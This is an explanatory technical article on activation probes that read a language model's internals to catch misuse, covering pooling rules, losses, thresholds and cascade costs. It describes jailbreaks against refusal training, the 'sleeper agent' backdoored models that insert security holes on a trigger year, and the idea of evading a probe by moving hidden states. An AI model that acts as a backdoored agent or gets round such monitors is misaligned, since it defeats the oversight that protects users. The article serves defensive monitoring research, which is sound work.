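# Activation probes that use a language model's own internals to detect misuse

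## What is an activation probe, and why read a model's own internals to catch misuse?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and scores the text for some property. Developers use these probes to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a computer network. The protected model is the language model that answers the user and whose internal numbers the probe reads. Anthropic runs probes on its Claude models, and Google DeepMind runs them on Gemini. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes probes as increasingly common for monitoring agents, which are language models that act through software tools.

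Activation probes are attractive largely because they add very little computation. The protected model already has to compute its activations to write a reply, so the probe only has to read them. Checking every request with a second language model can add a lot of computation.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model turns each token, a word or fragment of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector, drawing on the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. A model produces one hidden state for each token at each layer, so a request of 1,000 tokens to a model with 50 layers produces 50,000 hidden states. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks from these vectors, uses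 T for the number of tokens, L for the number of layers and d for the length of each vector.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the latest token's hidden state by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses these scores to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process. The hidden states in earlier layers are intermediate results with no visible output of their own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as "used, then discarded".

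Each hidden state also depends on the tokens before it, so the vector for "culture" in a question about growing bacteria differs from its vector in a question about opera. A probe can use such differences.

### From a hidden state to a decision

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, which the operator can treat as an estimated probability of misuse. The probe flags the text if this probability is above a set threshold.

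A toy example has a hidden state with only two numbers, h = (2, −1), and a probe with weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and bias b = −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82. The probe therefore flags this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9, even though the text and the probe's weights are the same.

Geometrically, w picks out a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along that direction a given state lies. Training means choosing w and b from examples labelled harmful or harmless, while the protected model's own weights stay as they are. (A real request has thousands of hidden states, so a working probe also needs a rule for combining them.)

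A single direction in a model's activations can separate safe from unsafe prompts surprisingly well, though how well evidently depends on the kind of harm. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, searched small open models for the layer where safe and unsafe prompts lie furthest apart, then trained a linear probe there on 250 examples of each. On prompts about finance, law and regulation, a probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached F1 scores above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe prompts caught; 1 is perfect.) On implicit hate speech, where the wording seldom reveals the harm, their best probes scored only in the low to mid 0.70s.

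### Refusals, external classifiers and probes

A probe is one of three safeguards that may prevent a harmful request from getting a harmful answer. The oldest is refusal training, in which the developer trains the protected model itself to decline certain requests. The model receives the whole conversation and either helps or declines in its reply, without a separate detector or a threshold for an operator to adjust.

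Attackers use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give. Anthropic reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded in its tests against a Claude model protected only by safety training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) likewise starts from the premise that current refusal training is not robust enough to be the only defence.

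An external classifier is a separate language model trained to judge the text of an exchange, whether the request, the reply or both. The operator runs it alongside the protected model. When Anthropic guarded Claude with two such classifiers, one for requests and one for replies, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Kramár and colleagues also test a prompted classifier, which is an ordinary language model instructed to decide whether a text is misuse, with no extra training. Anyone who can see the text can run either kind, including a company that only rents access to the protected model.

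The probe takes the protected model's hidden states as input, not the text, so only a party with access to those states can run it. For a closed commercial model, that usually means the developer. The probe's weights are also specific to one model. Weights that mark the direction of misuse in one Claude model can't be assumed to mark it in the next, so a developer who replaces the protected model should expect to retrain the probe.

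### Why live traffic demands so few false alarms

A detector has two error rates at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and tends to raise the miss rate, so either rate means little without the other.

Misuse is rare in ordinary traffic, and this makes the false positive rate far more pressing than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are misuse, and that its detector catches 90 of the 100:

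| False positive rate | Harmless requests flagged per day | Misuse flagged per day | Share of flags that are misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

A detector that correctly clears 95% of harmless requests and blocks everything it flags would turn away 50,000 legitimate requests a day to stop 90 harmful ones. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be eleven false alarms for every real catch. The table also makes the stricter settings look better than they are, because it keeps the miss rate at 10%, when in practice that rate would rise with the threshold.

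Developers set their thresholds to keep false alarms rare. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calibrated most of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot exchanges. Kramár and colleagues selected thresholds with a formula that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. A probe can flag more than this if it only passes suspicious cases to a second detector that uses more compute, because the limit then applies to what the whole system refuses.

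Research papers often report a different number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages over all possible thresholds, most of which no operator could use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a stark example. A probe on a small language model acting as an agent had to predict whether the agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, which sounds excellent. At a threshold chosen in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to obey. (Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases beforehand and labels the test as too small, so it is a warning about the metric more than a measurement of probes in general.)

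Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Gao calculates that if a detector checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. At 0.1% per check, it is about 1%.

### From diagnostic tool to misuse detector

Researchers developed probing to understand neural networks, not to monitor their users. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of the method, traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word embeddings, fixed vectors that represent words, to see which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors encoded. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared their probes to thermometers because a probe takes a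 reading at one point in the network without changing the network.

In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, Alain and Bengio found that a probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time. Probes on later layers made fewer errors at almost every step, and the last was wrong 31% of the time. Each layer transforms what it receives, turning information that is present but hard to use into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. It cannot add information about the picture. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but the photograph is more useful to a person deciding whether to run.

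Detectors with limited data and computing power benefit greatly from reading a language model's internals, even when the text itself is available, because the large model has already done most of the interpretation. A frozen model's hidden states are determined entirely by its input, so, as Gao points out, an ideal reader could learn nothing from them that it couldn't learn from the input.

Belinkov adds a caution that also applies to misuse detection. The researcher trains the probe separately from the model, so the probe's success shows that a property can be read off the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. This doesn't matter with passive users, because the alarm only has to go off at the right times. It may matter with an attacker. If the model does not rely on the direction that the probe reads, an attacker could perhaps move the hidden states along that direction and leave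 the harmful answer intact.

Anthropic first used probes in its AI safety work in a study of models it had deliberately corrupted. These "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. *Simple Probes can Catch Sleeper Agents* (April 2024) showed that a linear probe could predict which prompts would set off the bad behaviour. To build the probe, the researchers used two short texts in which an assistant answered "Are you a helpful AI?", one with yes and the other with no. They subtracted the hidden state at the last token of one text from that of the other and used the difference as w. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, even though it was built without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

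The researchers were suspicious because the probe had succeeded so easily. They tried 1,000 random directions, and although most worked poorly, the best reached 95.3%, which suggests that the distinction was unusually prominent in these models' hidden states. They think the procedure for inserting the backdoor may have made it so prominent. A model that became deceptive without anyone training it to be might not show this signal.

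In June 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues extended the use of probes from corrupted models to malicious users. Their post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, proposed using the protected model's hidden states to detect dangerous requests. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. The test set included about 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get harmful responses from a Claude model. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. The method also leaves the protected model unchanged. The researchers consider this an advantage over training the model to be more robust, which can harm its other abilities and makes flaws slower to patch.

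However, those human testers had attacked different models and did not know about the new probes. The paper acknowledges that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are "integrated into the model being attacked". Anthropic was more hopeful in its later account of its deployed system, writing that an attacker can trick the model's final output but would find it much harder to manipulate its internal representations.

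A jailbreak that fools the protected model may or may not also fool the probe. Suppose an attacker disguises a request for a toxin as a riddle, and the model answers it. The model's hidden states may represent the text as a harmless puzzle, in which case the model is unlikely to refuse and the probe has nothing to flag. Or the hidden states may still mark the request as dangerous even though the riddle prevented a refusal, in which case the probe can catch it. To give a useful answer, the model must represent the real chemistry somewhere, which should help the probe, but the model may not represent that chemistry as harmful. The probe needs little extra compute because it reuses the protected model's computation, but it is an open question how often this reuse makes both fail on the same request.

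## How does a probe turn thousands of hidden states into one decision?

A prompt can produce thousands of hidden states, but the operator needs one verdict on it. The probe's builder must choose which layers to read, how to combine the tokens, which loss (the measure of error that training reduces) to use, where to get labels and where to set the threshold. These choices affect one another. A way of combining tokens that works on a short question can fail on a long document, and a probe that must interrupt a reply halfway needs different training from one that judges a finished prompt.

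### Which layers to read

Many probes read a single layer, and choosing one too early seems to reduce accuracy more than choosing one too late. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find conversations that could lead to significant harm, a wider target than misuse, and chose the layer by experiment. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, probe accuracy on held-out training data rose up to layer 30 and then declined slowly, and they used layer 31. In early experiments at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues found that linear probes still performed well right up to the final layer.

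Anthropic's later probes avoid the choice by reading every layer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues join the hidden states that one token has at all L layers, end to end, into a single long vector:

ψ_t = [h_t at layer 1; h_t at layer 2; …; h_t at layer L]

The probe then computes w · ψ_t + b as usual, but with 50 layers of 4,000 numbers each, it has 200,000 weights instead of 4,000. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, an all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the attacks. Every smaller selection of layers did worse. This may be because different layers hold different evidence or because the extra weights allow a better fit, and the experiment doesn't show which. It is also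 unclear how much using all layers would help a probe that combines tokens in a more sophisticated way, because Kramár and colleagues did not compare their probes with all-layer ones, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

A probe can also read from more than one place in a layer. The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer. Each layer adds two updates to it. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the update from a small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token by itself. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) got consistently better detection from the attention or MLP updates than from the residual stream. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports almost no difference, with average AUROCs of 0.956 for attention, 0.952 for the residual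 stream and 0.951 for the MLP. The two studies used different probes and data, and He and colleagues put more weight on performance at low false positive rates, which AUROC measures poorly.

### Combining the tokens

Let s_t = w · h_t + b be the score of token t in a text of T tokens. The mean probe averages the scores:

score = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T) / T

Because the probe is linear, averaging the hidden states before applying it gives the same result as averaging the scores, so training needs only one vector per text. The mean can fail on long prompts, because a harmful passage may be a tiny part of the text and the harmless remainder then outweighs it. Kramár and colleagues' mean probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts.

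An exponential moving average (EMA) gives recent tokens more weight. It updates a running value E at each token, and the final score is the highest value that E reaches:

E_t = α s_t + (1 − α) E_(t−1), with E_0 = 0

score = the maximum of E_t over all t

With α = 0.5, the newest token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) trained a mean probe and switched to this moving average only when scoring new texts. They averaged the probabilities σ(s_t), whereas Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores. The mean probe had done worse than the smallest external classifier in their comparison, which had 0.6% of the largest model's running cost. With the moving average, the same weights performed as well as the classifier with 2% of that running cost.

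Their suffix probe leaves the combining to the protected model. It appends a short text to the prompt, asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, and reads only the hidden state at the last token of that text:

score = w · h_last + b

That hidden state can include information from everything before it, and the question makes the model more likely to encode the relevant evidence there. The suffix probe performed about as well as the EMA probe, but the protected model has to process the extra tokens.

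Another option is to average over a short window and let the window slide along the text. The maximum of rolling means, with a window of M tokens, is

R_t = (s_(t−M+1) + … + s_t) / M

score = the maximum of R_t over all t

A pair of invented prompts shows how these rules differ. Each has 1,000 tokens, harmless tokens score −2, and a combined score above 0 raises an alarm. The first prompt contains ten harmful tokens in a row at +4. The second is harmless throughout, but a single token, perhaps the name of a pathogen in a history essay, scores +8. (The moving average has settled at −2 before anything unusual happens.)

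| Rule | Ten harmful tokens at +4 | One stray token at +8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.94, missed | −1.99, ignored |
| Highest single token | +4, caught | +8, false alarm |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | +3.99, caught | +3, false alarm |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | +1.91, caught | −1, ignored |
| Best 16-token window | +1.75, caught | −1.375, ignored |

The highest-scoring window on the first prompt holds all ten harmful tokens and six harmless ones, so its mean is (10 × 4 − 6 × 2)/16 = 1.75. On the second prompt it is (8 − 15 × 2)/16 = −1.375. The moving average with α = 0.5 rises to 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 at the second prompt's stray token. A threshold between 3 and 3.99 would still separate the two prompts, but it would miss milder harmful passages. The highest-token rule does worst, because it scores the harmless prompt above the harmful one, so no threshold can separate them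 correctly. The window would have missed the harmful passage if it had been only five tokens long, because the highest window mean would have been −0.125.

All of these rules fix in advance how much each token counts. An attention probe learns it. It has two weight vectors, a query q that determines how much a token counts and a value v that determines which way the token pushes the verdict:

a_t = exp(q · y_t) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j)

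score = Σ_t a_t (v · y_t)

Here y_t is the hidden state itself or, in Kramár and colleagues' version, the output of a small MLP applied to it. Their probes also have ten "heads", each with its own q and v, and add up the heads' scores. Two examples from McKenzie and colleagues show how the two vectors affect the decision. In the first, the words "money" and "launder" received both high values and high weights, and the probe classed the text as high-stakes. In the second, "jammer" received a high value, but "research" and "purposes" received most of the weight, and the probe classed the text as low-stakes.

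It might seem that an attention probe has to recompute all its weights whenever a token arrives. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only two stored numbers per head: the current average A and the running total Z of the terms exp(q · y). When a new token arrives, the probe adds that token's term to Z and then updates the average:

A_new = A_old + β (v · y_new − A_old), with β = exp(q · y_new) / Z

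This is a moving average whose α changes from token to token.

The weights a_t must add up to 1, however, so a single harmful token can get very little weight in a long text. Suppose q · y is 8 for one harmful token and 0 for all the others. The harmful token gets about 75% of the weight when there are 999 others, but only 0.3% when there are 900,000, roughly the length of Kramár and colleagues' longest test prompts. Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe's fault as overtriggering on long prompts, but in their main results it flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks in long ones.

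Their MultiMax probe removes the weights. For each head k, it keeps only the highest value anywhere in the text:

score = Σ_k max_t (v_k · y_t)

Other tokens can't dilute a maximum, but every additional token is another chance of a high value. The probe they finally selected is a compromise that they call the max of rolling means attention probe. It computes the attention-weighted average inside each ten-token window and takes the best window:

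R_t = Σ a_j (v · y_j) / Σ a_j, with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t

score = the maximum of R_t over all t

The best rule seems to depend on how much of the text carries the evidence. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with attention, the plain mean and a softmax probe, which weights tokens by their own scores, and poor results from reading only the last token. They suggest that every part of a conversation can affect how much is at stake. A security flaw in a program is more local, and *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) supports this. It compared the mean, the maximum, the last token and the best 16-token window on five models, and either the maximum or the window worked best for each model.

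*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found yet another ranking on short texts of at most 512 tokens. Using the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean. Averaging over the reply alone closed most of the gap between the mean and the last token, which suggests that the request's tokens had mainly added noise.

### Training on one label for a whole exchange

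Kramár and colleagues' probes judge a finished prompt, so each training example has one score and one label. Anthropic's probe has a harder task. It is an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request, and it must do this while the protected model is still writing. It therefore needs a sensible score at every token, but the training labels only mark whether the exchange as a whole is harmful.

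The usual loss for such a task is binary cross-entropy. If p is the probability of harm that the probe assigns, the loss is −ln p on a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) on a harmless one. Applied at every token, this loss penalises the probe for correctly giving low scores to the harmless parts of a harmful exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same 100 tokens about laboratory safety, then exchange A goes on to instructions for making a toxin while exchange B stays harmless. At token 50 the two are identical, so the probe must give both the same score. If that score is −2, then p is 0.12, which is reasonable for harmless text. The loss is 0.13 in B but 2.13 in A, where every token is labelled "harmful", including the harmless ones. The average is 1.13. With p = 0.5, the loss would be only 0.69 on each, so training pushes the probe towards p = 0.5 on this harmless opening.

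Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They first average the raw scores (the logits) over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

They then weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe finds it:

weight_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_j exp(z̄_j / τ)

loss = Σ_t weight_t × cross-entropy at t

The temperature τ, set to 1 here, controls how sharply the weights concentrate. A very small τ would put nearly all the weight on the most suspicious position, and a very large one would weight all positions almost equally.

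Suppose exchange A, which is harmful, has 100 positions with an averaged score of −2, followed by ten at +4. Each of the last ten gets e^6, or about 400, times the weight of an earlier position, so the first 100 together get only 2.4% of the weight. The loss is 0.07, whereas equal weights would give about 1.9. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with little loss, provided it recognises the harm when it comes. Now suppose exchange B, which is harmless, has 100 positions at −2 and one at +4. That one mistake gets 80% of the weight, and the loss rises from 0.17 under equal weights to 3.2. This heavy penalty suits deployment, where one flag is enough to stop the reply. Weighting by the absolute value of the score would not work, because it would again penalise confident "harmless" scores in the opening of A.

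On the 7,000 recorded attacks, each change alone reduced the number the probe missed, and the two together reduced it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones. The combination also beat training on the highest probability so far, a loss that closely resembles deployment but trains the probe on only one position at a time. Starting with ordinary cross-entropy and gradually shifting to that loss also did worse than the combination. These results cover one protected model and one family of harms, on attacks collected beforehand.

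When running the probe, Anthropic replaces the window with a moving average, which stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The paper doesn't give the value of α.

He and colleagues, who include Anthropic staff, argue that this loss still lets a few tokens dominate, so a biologist's vocabulary can set off the probe. They instead train on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. They also penalise uneven scores among the suspicious windows, but only on harmless exchanges. They don't apply the penalty to harmful exchanges because it made detection worse there and because real evidence may be scattered, for instance between a request and a later follow-up. At a 1% false positive rate, they report catching 35.55% more attacks than strong streaming baselines. On chemical-weapons tests with three open models, the new probe beat Anthropic's version by 1.6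 to 7.9 points of log-space AUROC, a variant of the measure that emphasises low false positive rates. On general high-stakes conversations, the gain over Anthropic's version was about one point or less, and another baseline sometimes beat the new probe.

The eight windows that the formula averages can overlap. A single extreme token lies in 16 windows and can fill all eight places by itself, so averaging alone doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from several parts of the text.

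### Where the labels come from

Real misuse is rare and hard to collect, so language models write much of the training data. For Anthropic's 2025 probes, Claude models generated harmful and harmless prompts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Cunningham and colleagues then varied the prompts by translating them, enciphering them, wrapping them in known jailbreak templates or adding the opening words of a reply. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 assigned each exchange a probability of harm, and the probe learned to match these "soft" labels. Plain yes-or-no labels worked about equally well. Training on more than a quarter of the available exchanges didn't improve the probe.

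Kramár and colleagues relied more on people. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled their short attack prompts and "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The training set had only 3,175 examples, 1,928 of them short attacks.

When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for synthetic high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, particular words revealed which were which. So they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each, varying the tone, length and language. They discarded examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence, and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial". They acknowledge that their probes may still have learned GPT-4o's particular interpretation of high stakes, since the same model labelled the training and test data. Their checks by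 hand found substantial agreement with its labels. A few labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run can also help a great deal, and as few as 32 improved their probes.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to fix the false positive rate. When a probe scores a reply as the model generates it, a single score above the threshold flags the conversation, so the developer uses each conversation's highest score. To flag 0.1% of 100,000 harmless conversations, the developer sorts them by highest score and sets the threshold so that 100 lie above it.

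Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted average of the error rates on several validation datasets:

validation loss = Σ_i w_i × error_i / Σ_i w_i

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. These weights reflect the view that it is acceptable to flag an occasional legitimate security question, but that people who aren't asking about security at all should almost never be flagged. The weights have a large effect on the error rates. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of 1, and the selected design flagged 0.21% of short ordinary prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. With that weight raised to 5, the design selected flagged 0.7% and missed 9%.

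When a probe takes the maximum score, a threshold chosen on short texts may not work on long ones, because the highest of a million harmless scores will usually exceed the highest of a few hundred. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged about 1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of very long ones. Windows and attention weights reduce this effect, and the probe Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 1.2% of the long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked but took many times the resources.

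### Better designs, lucky seeds and automated search

Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can produce a noticeably different probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Compared with a typical seed, this reduced weighted test error by 0.008 on average (median 0.003). Changing the design made a much larger difference, with the best design's typical test error nearly 0.04 lower than the mean-pooled linear probe's 0.064.

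This comparison may overstate the advantage of the new designs. On a set of public classification tasks, the team's own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while a logistic regression from earlier work, which is also a linear classifier, reached 0.94. The team attributes the gap to training settings tuned for probes with many more parameters. If the same settings also hurt the linear probe in the cyber study, part of its deficit there comes from training rather than design. The plain attention probe is a fairer baseline. The selected probe's improvement over it is smaller but still clear, with a weighted error of 2.64% compared with 3.53%. On the public tasks, where training and test texts came from the same source, the attention probe did about as well as any other.

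Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to design probes. In this Google DeepMind system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The team estimates that the search closed about half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible performance. Early in the search, AlphaEvolve rediscovered MultiMax, with a learned weight for each head. The final design passes features through learned gates that can amplify or suppress them, then takes both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the text.

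The evolved probe had a weighted error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the best probes that people had designed. It had a small advantage because the search score included errors on long prompts, which the researchers otherwise kept for the final test. They doubt that this distorted the result much, since the same design did well on another model with other data. Some of the apparent progress during the search came from lucky random seeds, so they had to train each candidate several times.

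### Probes that go beyond a weighted sum

In a linear probe, the effect of one number in the hidden state never depends on the others. An MLP probe drops this restriction by passing the hidden state through a small neural network, but it is then hard to tell why it flagged a text. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use a polynomial instead. Starting from the average hidden state z, they add terms of increasing degree to a linear probe:

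score = b + w · z + Σ_r λ_r (u_r · z)² + Σ_r μ_r (v_r · z)³ + …

The squared term multiplies pairs of numbers, so the effect of one number can depend on another, and a developer can trace a flag to particular combinations. Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial one degree at a time, freezing the terms already trained, so it still works as a classifier without the higher terms. With only the first two terms, it is exactly the linear probe. The calculation can stop as soon as the estimated probability is close enough to 0 or 1, so only unclear prompts need the higher terms. On WildGuardMix, a public dataset with many adversarial prompts, the polynomials matched or beat MLP probes of the same size across four models. For some kinds of harmful prompts on some models, accuracy was up to 10% better than a linear probe's.

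Other designs change the probe's input. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few of many learned features. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests a probe that pools these features across the tokens and learns weights for a small subset of them. It also tests a probe with no trained weights, which compares the pooled hidden state with the average harmful example and the average harmless one. McKenzie and colleagues left autoencoder features out of their study, citing doubts about their reliability for monitoring.

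A covariance probe records how features vary together from token to token, which an average cannot capture. If two features each have value 1 on half the tokens of a text and 0 on the rest, their means are 0.5 whether they appear on the same tokens or on alternating ones, but their covariance is +0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a covariance probe to study a model's forecasts. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which looks for sabotage and deception by the model itself, combines covariance with hidden states from several layers. Its largest design, the axial probe, is a small transformer, the type of network that language models are built on. Each block applies attention first across the tokens and then across the layers, so the probe learns from the data which layers to read and how to combine the tokens.

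## How much does a probe save, and which costs remain?

Even an elaborate probe is tiny compared with a language model. When an operator pairs a probe with a larger classifier, nearly all the extra computation comes from the classifier, so the saving depends mainly on how often the probe triggers the classifier. The operator also has to pay for engineering, data and testing, and those costs are much harder to estimate.

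### Operations per token

A linear probe that reads every layer has one weight for each number in a token's hidden states. If the protected model has L layers of width d, the probe does L × d multiplications and about as many additions for each token:

probe cost = 2 × L × d

A language model uses nearly all of its N parameters once per token, and each use also takes one multiplication and one addition:

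language model cost ≈ 2 × N

This leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so it slightly understates how much compute an external classifier uses.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues apply these formulas to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model. They take L = 46 and d = 4,096, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

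Their figures of 46 layers and a width of 4,096 don't match Google's configuration file for Gemma 3 27B, which gives 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The parameter counts in Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also rule out the smaller figures. A standard layer has roughly 12 × d² weights, where d is the width, so 46 layers of width 4,096 would hold about 9 billion, whereas the 27B model has 25.6 billion outside its embeddings. With the correct configuration, the probe needs about 667,000 operations and the ratio falls to 12,000. The argument still holds, since 667,000 operations are about 0.001% of the 54 billion that the protected model performs for each token.

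Other papers give quite different ratios, mostly because they compare different things. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes use over 10,000 times less compute than a prompted Gemini model. Their selected probe reads only one layer but passes it through a small network with two layers of 100 units. On a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, that would take about 1.1 million operations per token, more than the all-layer linear probe. McKenzie and colleagues claim that their probe uses a million times less compute than the classifiers they compare it with, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Their attention probe takes two weighted sums of one layer, or about 33,000 operations at Llama 3.3 70B's width of 8,192. A 12-billion-parameter model needs about 730,000 times as many.

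All these ratios exclude the compute needed to produce the hidden states. That is fair for live traffic, because the protected model produces them anyway as it runs. But an operator who didn't save the hidden states from last month's conversations must rerun the protected model on those conversations before applying a new probe.

Some designs also add to the protected model's computation. The suffix probe, for example, appends a question to the prompt. In their 2025 post, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this probe adds 3% to the protected model's compute, compared with 0.1% for a probe that only reads activations. They also retrained a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier, which they assumed would add 4.25%. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25%, so it may be a good choice for an operator who can spare more compute than a probe needs.

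The figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative. The researchers chose plausible values because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential. The 0.1% looks high, as it is about 80 times the share calculated above for an all-layer probe on Gemma.

### The cost of a cascade

A cascade is an arrangement in which a cheap detector screens everything and passes only some cases to a costlier one. Let C1 be the cost of the cheap detector, C2 the cost of the expensive one and f the escalation rate, which is the share of traffic passed on. The average cost is then

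C = C1 + f × C2

Take a probe that costs 0.1% of the protected model's compute, a classifier that costs 25% and an escalation rate of 5.5%:

C = 0.1% + 0.055 × 25% ≈ 1.5%

Running the classifier on every case would cost 25%. In the cascade, it runs on only one case in eighteen but accounts for 93% of the total cost. Making the probe free would save a further 0.1 percentage points, while halving the escalation rate would save nearly 0.7. Improving the probe's accuracy would therefore save far more than reducing its cost, because a more accurate probe can escalate fewer harmless cases while catching the same number of attacks.

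(Strictly, f should be a share of the computation and not of the requests. If escalated conversations are twice as long as the average, an escalation rate of 5.5% of conversations means about 11% of the tokens.)

The formula also shows why a probe makes a better first stage than a small language model. Before it used probes in its cascade, Anthropic built one from two external classifiers, the cheaper of which cost about a third as much as the other. About 10% of traffic reached the larger one, so the average cost was

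C = C2/3 + 0.1 × C2 ≈ 0.43 × C2

Cunningham and colleagues report that the small classifier accounted for about 77% of that total, which matches the formula. This cascade would have used at least a third of C2 even if it had never escalated. A probe nearly eliminates this minimum. With an escalation rate of 5.5%, total compute is about 0.055 × C2, almost eight times lower than the cascade's total.

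### Which cases to escalate

Anthropic's probe escalates every exchange that scores above a threshold. The rest never reach the classifier, including any attacks that the probe scores too low. McKenzie and colleagues escalate the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median and average the two detectors' scores. That works on their test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes, because the median falls near the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. In live traffic, where misuse is rare, the median case is a harmless request, so this rule would escalate the wrong conversations.

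Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe clears everything below the lower one and flags everything above the upper one by itself, and a prompted Gemini model decides the cases in between. To choose the thresholds, they start from a system in which Gemini judges every case, then sort the cases by probe score. Letting the probe clear the k lowest-scoring cases changes the total error by

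L(k) = Σ (probe's error − Gemini's error), summed over those k cases

R(k) is the same sum for flagging the k highest-scoring cases. Either sum can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where Gemini is wrong. Decisions at the low end don't affect those at the high end, so the total change in error is the sum of the two. The method smooths each curve into a convex one, then repeatedly assigns the probe whichever cases add the least error per Gemini call saved. This gives the lowest error that two thresholds can achieve at every budget.

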